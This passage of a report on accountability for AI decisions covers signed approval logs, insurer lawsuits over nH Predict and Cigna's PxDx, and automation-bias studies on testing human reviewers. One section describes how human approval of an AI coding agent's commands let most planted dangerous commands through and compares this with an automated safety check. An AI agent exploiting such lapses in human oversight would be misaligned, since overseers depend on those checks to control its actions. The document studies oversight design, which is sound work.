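One remedy is to give each agent its own identity and key, with no right to approve anything. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend a standard called SPIFFE, which ties cryptographic identities to running software rather than people. The log then shows separately what the agent prepared and what a person approved. This is manageable inside one company but less settled between companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among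 the gaps that need to be filled for its recommended controls to work.

Keys held by people need an enrolment procedure. Someone checks the head of claims' identity in person and issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to her. The insurer has it revoked on the day she leaves or loses the authority to approve. If the insurer issues the certificates itself, a stranger checking the records again has to trust the insurer, so an outside issuer is better.

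Her private key should be kept in a hardware device that generates the key internally and doesn't export it. An agent or thief with full control of her laptop then can't copy the key, and the device can require a fingerprint or PIN before each use. Hardware doesn't remove every risk. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack that researchers tried on commercial hardware security modules, which many companies use to store signing keys. The attack works only against a raw form of RSA, a widely used signature method, and needs billions of requests to the key. If an approval key is used a few hundred times a year, the device should block further requests long before that.

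Records may also need to outlast the methods used to sign them. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026), a Taiwanese article on rumours that RSA had been broken, reports that the US standards agency NIST decided in October to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, because a large enough quantum computer could break both. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST said on 3 December it would publish a faster timetable, but gave no new dates. The replacements may not last either. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that Anthropic had just disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them, though experts think it falls far short of breaking either as used today. US agencies see no immediate, widespread threat.

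If a signature method is broken in 2034, anyone could forge an approval from the head of claims and date it 14 April. The log would still expose the forgery, because the forged statement would not match the codes the auditor received that spring. The log depends on hash functions, which known quantum attacks weaken far less than common signature methods. An insurer that must defend a decision years later should therefore protect the log and its outside copies at least as carefully as the signatures, and should be able to change signature methods without rebuilding its release system.

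A hardware key can still sign the wrong thing if one unlocking in the morning covers the whole day. The remedy is a fresh confirmation for each approval, tied to the exact statement. The release system generates a random number for this approval and sends the device

challenge = hash(statement + random number)

and the device signs the challenge only after she touches it and enters her PIN. A confirmation from last week won't work, because the random number has changed, and a confirmation for one version won't work for another, because the statement has. Many login systems have the device sign only the random number. That proves she was present but doesn't connect her presence to any document, so an insurer that reuses its login keys for approvals should check which kind it has.

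Most of these devices have no screen, so she relies on her laptop to show her what she is signing. An attacker who controls the laptop could display the April version and submit a different one for her signature. If her phone also showed the statement, the attacker would have to control both the laptop and the phone. She can still hand the device and PIN to her assistant. The insurer can make that a disciplinary offence, but cryptography can't detect it.

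If the vendor updated the system weekly, she would have to confirm about 50 versions a year of this system alone. She could instead sign one statement, with an expiry date, approving the process for testing updates. The testing software could then sign each version that passed, using its own key and citing her statement. The log would accurately show one decision by a person and about 50 by a machine under her authority.

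## The case against relying on human sign-off

Even a perfect signed log would not have shortened the customer's wait in the fraud queue, and sceptics say sign-off can also do harm. Their best evidence comes from a dispute over nursing-home care for older Americans, in which the company's main defence is that a doctor made every refusal.

### nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health programme for people over 65. After a hospital stay, its insurers pay for nursing home care only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria. The company naviHealth manages this care for several insurers, using a program named nH Predict. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer,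 bought naviHealth in 2020.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Shortly before that date, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Her insurer was another naviHealth client, and her case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so it is evidence about how a doctor used the estimate, not about UnitedHealth.

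At UnitedHealth's naviHealth unit, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, run the program, gather the records and recommend either more care or a refusal. Only a medical director, who is a physician, can refuse. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, coordinators had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the program's projection in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. If a coordinator's ten patients were projected to stay 100 days in total, the 2023 target allowed a difference of less than one day.

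The 1% target leaves very little room for a patient who recovers slowly. A nursing-home trade group told the Senate about a patient with a projected stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. Unless other patients left early, those 16 days would use up the whole allowance on 1,600 projected days, or about 94 patients at 17 days each, while one coordinator had 27 patients on her list.

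Former coordinators told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing goals that included this target and paperwork deadlines. In 2021, other staff complained that a medical director kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

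UnitedHealth replied that the program is a guide, that medical directors deny care based on Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of the complaint about the medical director and trains its doctors to read every document. The accounts of pressure come from a handful of former employees, some of whom found the program useful and objected only to how managers applied it. But the evidence for the targets comes from documents, and the company confirmed the 1% figure in its reply.

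Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota on 14 November 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on UnitedHealth's written promise that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court will therefore consider who made the decisions, not whether the patients should have had more care.

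UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it, and that about 122 medical directors can refuse it after reviewing each patient individually and without relying on the nH Predict program. The company accepts that coordinators use the program to help choose when to review patients, but says the coordinators make the final choice.

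In March 2026, nearly 28 months after the suit began, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to identify the people who designed and approved nH Predict. The District Court's *Order* (2026) also requires the company to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over documents about the board, about whether the program was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and about how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, that figure cannot separate their effects.

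The case is still some way from a verdict. The families want to recover the extra premium they say they paid for a doctor's review they did not get, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). On 1 September the District Court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the "filed rate" doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to reopen prices filed with a regulator. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no judgment and no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A parallel suit against Humana, another naviHealth client, is at a similar stage, with the plaintiffs' expert reports due on 15 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

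### Blaming the nearest person

Lynch had no power over the estimate or the target, but she was the person families could see, and they screamed at her when she told them payment would stop. She said that she was only the messenger and that a doctor made the final decision.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, the human operator nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology. Memex's *This morning's Observer column* applies the term to the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight, and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

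The Uber case only partly supports the argument. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, although Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. But investigators also found that the driver, who could be both a convenient person to blame and partly at fault, had been looking at a phone. Elish's cases are also well-known accidents, so they show that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does.

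At the home insurer, the person most likely to take the blame is the claims handler who left the kitchen-fire claim in the fraud queue in June. The file shows the handler's login and a date. When the regulator's letter arrives, the insurer could name the handler as the accountable human within an afternoon, though the handler could neither hire investigators nor change how many claims the system flagged. The head of claims would be in much the same position if the board had announced the launch date before she signed. A better signature makes this worse, because it leaves her less able to show that someone else made the real decision.

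### How a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green's objection comes earlier in the process, at the point of purchase. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which a journal published the following year, Green examined rules that let public bodies use algorithms as long as a person oversees the results. The argument has four steps:

1. People are mostly bad at the job these rules give them. They accept poor advice from an algorithm and override good advice.
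2. The algorithm's errors therefore reach the public much as they would have without a reviewer.
3. The promise of a reviewer nevertheless reassures everyone, so the agency buys a system that it would otherwise have had to justify on its own merits.
4. When the system does harm, the agency can point to the reviewer.

The first step is an empirical claim, and the whole argument depends on the evidence for it. The third step is harder to test because it concerns purchases that would not have happened under a different rule, but it fits how approvals tend to read. For example, the home insurer's record includes the limit "no refusal without a handler". That limit allowed the board to assume that handlers would deal with any mistakes. Without it, the board would probably have asked how often the system flags honest customers and how long they wait.

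Regulators have since accepted part of Green's diagnosis but not the conclusion. The FCA and the EU AI Act both acknowledge that reviewers can fail, yet still count a human reviewer as a safeguard. If UnitedHealth's defence succeeds by proving that a doctor signed every refusal, Green's followers will say the case has proved their point, because a signature will have settled a dispute about whether patients got the care they needed.

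### When nobody decides

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to an organisation's decision that no one person seems responsible for it. Elish's argument depends on there being a better target for the blame higher up, but in such cases there may not be one.

The designers of naviHealth's program could say that they had built a reasonable estimate from similar patients. The executives who set the 1% target could say that it applied to an average and didn't require anyone to send a particular patient home. A coordinator could say that she had no power to refuse care, and a medical director that he had applied Medicare's criteria to the file in front of him. Even if all four statements were true, a patient who still needed intravenous antibiotics could lose her funding. According to the judge's order,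 thousands of people were involved in issuing notices that ended care.

The home insurer's overloaded fraud team was a small version of this problem, and the remedy there was for the head of claims to sign for anything that four specialists' statements left out. Sceptics doubt that anybody could do the same for 2,000 coordinators, 122 doctors, a target and a program. Digital signatures would not help, because the log would fill up with accurate statements about separate pieces of work, and none about how they fit together.

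### What sceptics would verify instead

Sceptics want an auditor or regulator to spend less time on who approved the system and more on what it did. At the home insurer, that means counting the genuine claims in the fraud queue and measuring how long each has waited. By the end of June, anyone with access to the queue could have seen a backlog of more than 200 claims.

Results also need careful interpretation, because the easiest ones to find are often misleading. The families allege that more than 90% of UnitedHealth's refusals are reversed on appeal. Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* reports that the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that means 0.2% of the people who are refused, it must be far too low for this kind of care. Ross and Herman count more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against decisions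 to end rehabilitation. At a rate of 0.2%, insurers would have made over 113 million such decisions in a programme with about 31 million members.

A reversal rate covers only the refusals that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses care 10,000 times, 500 patients appeal and 450 win. The insurer was wrong at least 450 times, but it could have been wrong as many as 9,950 times. To estimate its error rate, it could ask outside doctors to review 400 refusals chosen at random. If they judged 80 of them wrong, the true rate would probably be between 16% and 24%. naviHealth told STAT that it did not know its own denial rates, which is a more serious failing than a missing signature.

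Strict liability would attach a financial cost to those results, because it makes an organisation pay for harm without anybody having to prove carelessness. Suppose the home insurer owed an honest customer €100 for every week of waiting beyond the second. The customer with the burned kitchen would receive €900. If 30 of each week's 44 flagged claims were honest and waited as long, each week's intake would cost the insurer €27,000, enough to pay for many fraud investigators. Nobody would need to establish what the head of claims had read. Current law does not go this far. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability makes manufacturers of defective software strictly liable for injury and damage to property, but the home insurer did not make the software, and a late payment falls into neither category of harm.

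A liability insurer could add a check before launch. If it had to cover those payments, it would have its own reason to ask for the test results, and to charge more or refuse cover if they looked weak. But the insurer would need to price the risk, and there are few past claims to go on. Cheap cover also gives a deployer less reason to be careful.

Green's remedy is institutional review. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to show that using it is appropriate at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. For a private company, the nearest equivalent is an independent board with the power to stop a purchase. UnitedHealth has an AI Review Board, but the company argued that the board's work was irrelevant to the lawsuit, and the families needed a court order to learn who sat on it. So a review board also needs named members and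 records, which are some of the checks the sceptics wanted to replace.

### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of sign-off point out that an organisation acts only through people. Strict liability can make a fraud queue expensive, but somebody still has to notice the cost and have the authority to halt the system. Somebody at naviHealth chose a 1% target and could have chosen 10%. Verification should focus on that person, who could explain and reverse the choice, rather than on a coordinator who could not.

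Victims also need more than money. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing home in August 2020, the notice came at 4 p.m. on a Friday, while she still could not put weight on her broken leg. Her daughter told STAT that she made about 100 phone calls to find out why and to look for somewhere her mother could go. By the time a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full, in November, Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. A no-fault payment would have spared her the hearing, but in August she needed someone who could review the decision and change it.

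The third reply concerns fines. Ross and Herman report that Medicare's fines are usually too small to matter to a health plan's finances, and they estimate that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year by limiting nursing-home stays. An organisation that weighs only money will keep up a profitable practice unless

penalty > gain ÷ probability of having to pay

If a practice is worth $300 million a year and the company has a one-in-five chance of being penalised, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion for each year to make it unprofitable. Even if the penalty were that high, shareholders would pay it, perhaps years after the managers who earned bonuses on the savings had left. The Minnesota suit began in November 2023, and the court had given no judgment by mid-September 2026. The UK's regime for senior managers exists partly to address this problem by putting the managers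 themselves at risk.

These replies largely answer Elish. Her argument is a good reason to refuse a handler's or coordinator's signature and require one from someone who controls the budget, the target and the off switch. An auditor can check for that control by asking what the signatory has changed or stopped.

Sign-offs only partly solve the problem of many hands. A company can make one executive sign for the combined effect of the estimate, the target and the reviews, so that she can't later say it was nobody's job. But she can't see that effect without the measured results that the sceptics are asking for.

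They do not address Green's argument. A senior, well-informed signatory who can explain everything may still have bought a bad system because she trusted the reviewers to catch its mistakes. If the home insurer wants to count its handlers as a safeguard, it should first measure how many of the system's errors they catch. Until then, the board should judge the system as if it had no handlers.

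## Does a signature show that the signer examined the decision?

Somebody should measure how well the home insurer's head of claims, adjuster and validator check the system, as well as how well the handlers do, because all three signed for it too. People who favour named managers, professional licences or digital signatures disagree about who should sign and in what form, but they all need signatories to have examined what they sign. If the head of claims approved the system without examining it, a regulator can still fine her, and a log can still show that her key signed the April version, but her approval did nothing to prevent a bad launch.

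Sceptics think people approve by reflex most of the time. Defenders of sign-off think this happens mainly where an organisation gives people too much to approve and makes refusing difficult. Researchers can test both views by giving people wrong answers and counting how many they accept.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a handler leaves an honest claim in the fraud queue because the system put it there. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a fraudulent claim in the queue for immediate payment. The insurer's handlers mostly look at the fraud queue, so their reviews reveal little about errors of omission.

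Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes dermatologists whose accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice, so deference can also fade.

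Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks like those in their own jobs. Five of the nine paid online crowdworkers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did realistic work and still showed the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

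This supports the case for sign-off, since a qualified practitioner who cares about the result should do better than the average laboratory volunteer. But thirteen is a small number of studies, and a handler hurrying through a long queue may be more like a crowdworker than like a specialist considering one patient.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Automation bias accounted for 9.0% of responses in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't take a high rejection rate as proof of careful review.

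### A dangerous command in a routine queue

Claude Code is an Anthropic program in which an AI agent writes and runs software. Its users could approve each command before the agent ran it, or let an automated check called auto mode decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment on how well people decide which commands to approve.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

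Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It let through 116, and testers caught only six of those, or about one in 20. The other 110 got past both. A company that puts a bored reviewer behind a good filter should expect the reviewer to catch roughly the same share of what the filter misses, unless the company changes how the reviewer works.

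The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read closely than a developer with a live customer database. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode and planned to make it the default a week later. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If testers who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts sooner, part of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect which testers got that far, not fatigue.

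The low catch rate is still hard to dismiss, because the command was clearly dangerous and the prompt asked for a decision about it. Anthropic's records of ordinary use also suggest that people give these prompts little scrutiny. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably harmless. At some point, 62% of users have switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

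### Is a deployment decision more like a command or a plan?

The same users behave quite differently when Claude presents a plan before starting work. They reject 39% of plans, against 3% of single commands.

The approval of 14 April was more like approving a plan than approving a single command. The head of claims received one proposal, in terms she understood, before anyone had installed anything. A request to approve a single command arrives in the middle of other work, often as the thirtieth of the day, and the person approving it may not know what the command does.

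But an organisation can easily make approving plans resemble approving commands. The insurer's register lists 300 approvals a year, about six a week. If one manager gets the week's approvals on Friday afternoon as a list with a button beside each, she will probably treat them as developers treat permission prompts. Weekly updates from the vendor would add to the list. The handlers' daily reviews resemble approving commands however the insurer arranges them.

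The 39% figure shows that users have opinions about plans, but not that they find the dangers in them. People reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved plans contained a serious fault. Similarly, the head of claims would have opinions about which claims deserve fast payment, but not necessarily about the fraud team's capacity until somebody asked her.

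### When refusing takes more work than approving

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested whether the design of a review changes how well people do it in *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in a journal in April 2026). They paid 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a number that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the number correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the numbers themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

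They varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Some participants only had to mark a number as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.
- The first three numbers were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong numbers.

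Participants who had to type in the right number marked fewer numbers as wrong. They let more wrong numbers through but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was about the same, 68% against 66%. Whether this matters depends on which kind of error does more harm. A handler who has to write a justification for moving a claim out of the fraud queue, but not for leaving it there, will probably leave more honest customers waiting.

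Neither the early numbers nor the bonus made a difference. Perhaps the bonus was too small, few participants expected to win it, or they were already doing their best. A 75 pence bonus is a poor substitute for the risk of losing a career. Other experiments have varied accountability directly.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more of the mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct numbers. The researchers did not assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, the person who proposed an AI system is probably among its keenest supporters, so they would be a poor choice to review its output.

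All participants saw a suggested answer, so the experiment can't show how much worse they did than they would have alone. The task was also short, and checking ten tables leaves little time to get tired. The researchers think the effort of typing in corrections might matter more over a longer session.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reporters have also found evidence of how quickly reviewers sign off on decisions in ordinary business. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, examined internal records of Cigna, a large US health insurer. Over two months in 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

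One Cigna medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average pace of 1.2 seconds per claim. Another doctor who had worked for Cigna told reporters, "We literally click and submit." One of the claims the director denied was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself. He received a letter with the director's signature that said the test was not "medically necessary".

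Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up payment of covered claims and identifies claims whose diagnosis codes don't meet Cigna's coverage policies. According to Cigna, a medical director then looks at the codes, the policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

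Patients filed the lawsuit in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its health plans, which require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, allowed this process. Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). But he was deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He interpreted the plans' requirement but did not find that Cigna had broken it. He also dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs and the patients' claim for the benefits themselves.

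Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Arguments on that request will run until March 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent on each claim.

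Whether 1.2 seconds is too short depends on what the signature certifies. A person could check two codes against a list almost that quickly, and software could do it without a doctor, but nobody can read a patient's file in that time. Van Terheyden's letter presented the result as a medical judgement, and the families suing over nH Predict similarly rely on UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians make the decisions. If an organisation states exactly what its signatory checked, an auditor can compare the time spent with the work claimed.

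### A lawyer's login in other people's hands

A signature can even appear on a document that the signer never reviewed. National Law Review reports that in a New York federal case involving a company called LiveVideo, the plaintiff's lawyer let others use his login for the court's electronic filing system. They filed papers that carried his typed signature but that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained an AI tool's remark to its user, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text".

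In September 2025 the court imposed a $10,000 penalty on the lawyer and his client together, referred him to its grievance committee and restricted further filings. More motions followed, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, and the lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of them. The brief opposing further sanctions also cited cases that did not exist. On 9 June 2026 the court awarded the other side $85,056 in fees and costs and referred him to the committee again.

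The filing system recorded an authorised user each time. The judges learned from unusually crude mistakes in the papers that the lawyer had not done the work. A competent forger or a better AI tool would have left them much less to notice. The lawyer remained responsible because he could not delegate his duty to check. That rule helps a court decide whom to punish, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether anybody read a particular document.

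### How to test a signatory

Organisations can test reviewers by seeding their work with errors. At the home insurer, the risk department could take old claims that investigators had cleared, change the names and dates, and add them to the fraud queue. A handler who moves one to the payment queue has caught the error. The department would keep a list of the seeded claims so that none is paid.

Suppose a handler catches 17 of 20 seeded errors, which is 85%. Twenty is a small number, and a worse handler could have been lucky. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true catch rate, p, at which a handler would catch 17 or more out of 20 only 2.5% of the time:

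Σ (k = 17 to 20) C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20−k) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.62

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 20. The upper end, about 97%, is the rate at which the handler would catch 17 or fewer of the 20 errors only 2.5% of the time. The handler might therefore miss anywhere from one error in 30 to almost two in five.

Catching 170 of 200 also gives 85%, but the interval narrows to about 79% to 90%. At four seeded claims a week, reaching 200 would take 50 weeks. If five handlers share the work equally, each will have seen only 40. A handler who catches 34 of those 40 has an interval of about 70% to 94%, so the insurer can estimate the team's catch rate much more precisely than any one handler's.

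The kind of errors planted matters as much as the number. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers, about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell of the table, and 31% of mistakes recognisable only by understanding the reporting rules. The same reviewers could therefore look excellent or poor, depending on which kind an auditor planted. The insurer should take its seeded errors from mistakes its system has made, and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

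Review times are mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and a simple comparison showed no link between time and accuracy. However, slower participants were more accurate in a model that accounted for other factors. If the head of claims had a 60-page report open for only 40 seconds, she didn't read it, but having it open for two hours wouldn't prove that she did, because she may have been doing something else.

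An auditor can also check how often a reviewer overrules the system, but needs an independent estimate of how often the reviewer should. Suppose an outside check finds that 30 of the 44 claims sent to the fraud team each week are honest. If the handlers move only three a week to the payment queue, they are catching at most one in ten of the system's errors. Without the outside check, three a week could equally mean that the system seldom makes mistakes. Written reasons let a second reader judge whether the reviewer was right to overrule the system in each case. Given what happened when overruling it took extra work, the insurer should ask for a one-sentence explanation of every decision, including decisions to leave a claim with the fraud team.

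An auditor may learn more from a short conversation with the head of claims than from any log. The auditor could ask her, without notice and within a day or two of the approval, how many claims a week the system will send to the fraud team and how many the team can clear. In April the answers were 44 and 20, and anyone who knew both would have seen that the team could not keep up.

Another test is to record the reviewer's own judgement before showing them the AI's answer. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, and according to *Trusting the Tool* it reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people can make more accurate decisions when they form a view first and then check it against the AI.

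The record also lets an auditor measure automation bias as *Stuck on Suggestions* describes, by counting the correct first judgements that people abandon for the system's wrong answer. Suppose a handler gives a first opinion on 40 claims that the system put in the wrong queue, and is right about 30 of them. If the handler then sees the system's answers and changes 12 of those 30 to match, they have abandoned 40% of their correct judgements. The system will sometimes correct the handler, so the auditor should also count the wrong first judgements that the handler changes to the right answer.

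Doing every review twice would use up much of the time the system saves, so the insurer would probably repeat only a sample. The head of claims can do something similar with little effort. Before she opens the validator's report, or an AI summary of it, she can write down which results would make her refuse.

People can game all of these tests.

| Test | How people can game it | What makes that harder |
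|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Handlers warn each other about recycled claims; a manager plants only easy mistakes | Someone outside the department chooses the errors and changes them often |
| Time per review | Reviewers leave the file open while doing something else | The auditor uses times only to expose reviews that are too short |
| Rate and reasons of rejection | Reviewers refuse a few trivial items each week and paste in a standard reason | A second reader checks a sample of refusals and approvals |
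| Questions about the file | An assistant or an AI tool writes a briefing note | The auditor gives no notice and asks about matters that a summary would omit |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Reviewers type anything to unlock the answer, or look it up on another screen | The auditor scores first judgements against known answers |

### Approvals that happen once

Most of these tests depend on repetition, so they suit the handlers, who make the same kind of decision every day, far better than the head of claims, who may approve a system as important as the claims queue once a year. If she is tested with one planted error and catches it, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Catching five out of five would raise the lower end only to 48%, and at one test a year that would take until 2031.

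The insurer could give ten managers the kind of doctored file it might use to choose a validator, with a staffing plan that contradicts the validator's forecast. The results would show how well managers of that kind read such files and which faults they often miss. But like Anthropic's testers, they would be working on something that wasn't theirs. Putting an error in a real file would be more realistic, but someone would have to be ready to stop the launch if the manager missed it. The manager might also reasonably trust the next validator's report less.

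The testers and crowdworkers in these experiments reviewed a series of small items, so their catch rates don't transfer to an executive's decision about whether an organisation should use an AI system. For a single approval, an investigator can look for what the signatory asked or changed before signing, such as a question sent back to the validator, a lower limit on the size of claims, or a new condition for stopping. These show that she read at least part of the file, but not that she would have noticed the 24 extra claims a week that the fraud team had no time to clear.

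## Does personal accountability make people more careful?

A head of claims may send a question back to the validator because her own name is going on the approval, or because she always asks questions. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to require names, because Mills and others argue for naming a manager partly on the grounds that it changes conduct before anything goes wrong. If naming people doesn't change what they do, it still gives the regulator somebody to question and the customer somebody to complain to, but the insurer could not count her signature among its safeguards.

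Psychologists have tested the claim since the 1990s by making some people answer for their decisions, leaving others alone, and counting the mistakes.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured the kind of errors that accountability would have to reduce. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average, though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly, so removing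 it would have made overall performance worse.

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, checked the aid more often and made fewer errors of both kinds. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias.

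When the same researchers tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays, assigning accountability made no significant difference. Going back over the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

The experimenter's request may have added little because the pilots already felt accountable to their employers and passengers. Or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, without that feeling making them more careful. An after-the-fact analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the insurer's head of claims resembles the pilots more than the students. If she already answers to a board and a regulator, one more signature may change very little, but it might matter a good deal for a junior analyst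 whom nobody has ever questioned.

When they explained their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. Auditors should therefore check what a signatory says in an interview against the file, even when the signatory is being honest.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which they had to identify targets with the help of an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but the gap disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. This effect would be useful in a safeguard, since the insurer doesn't know beforehand whether it has bought a good system. But the students were split across four combinations of conditions, with only about 13 in each, so the result is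 weak evidence.

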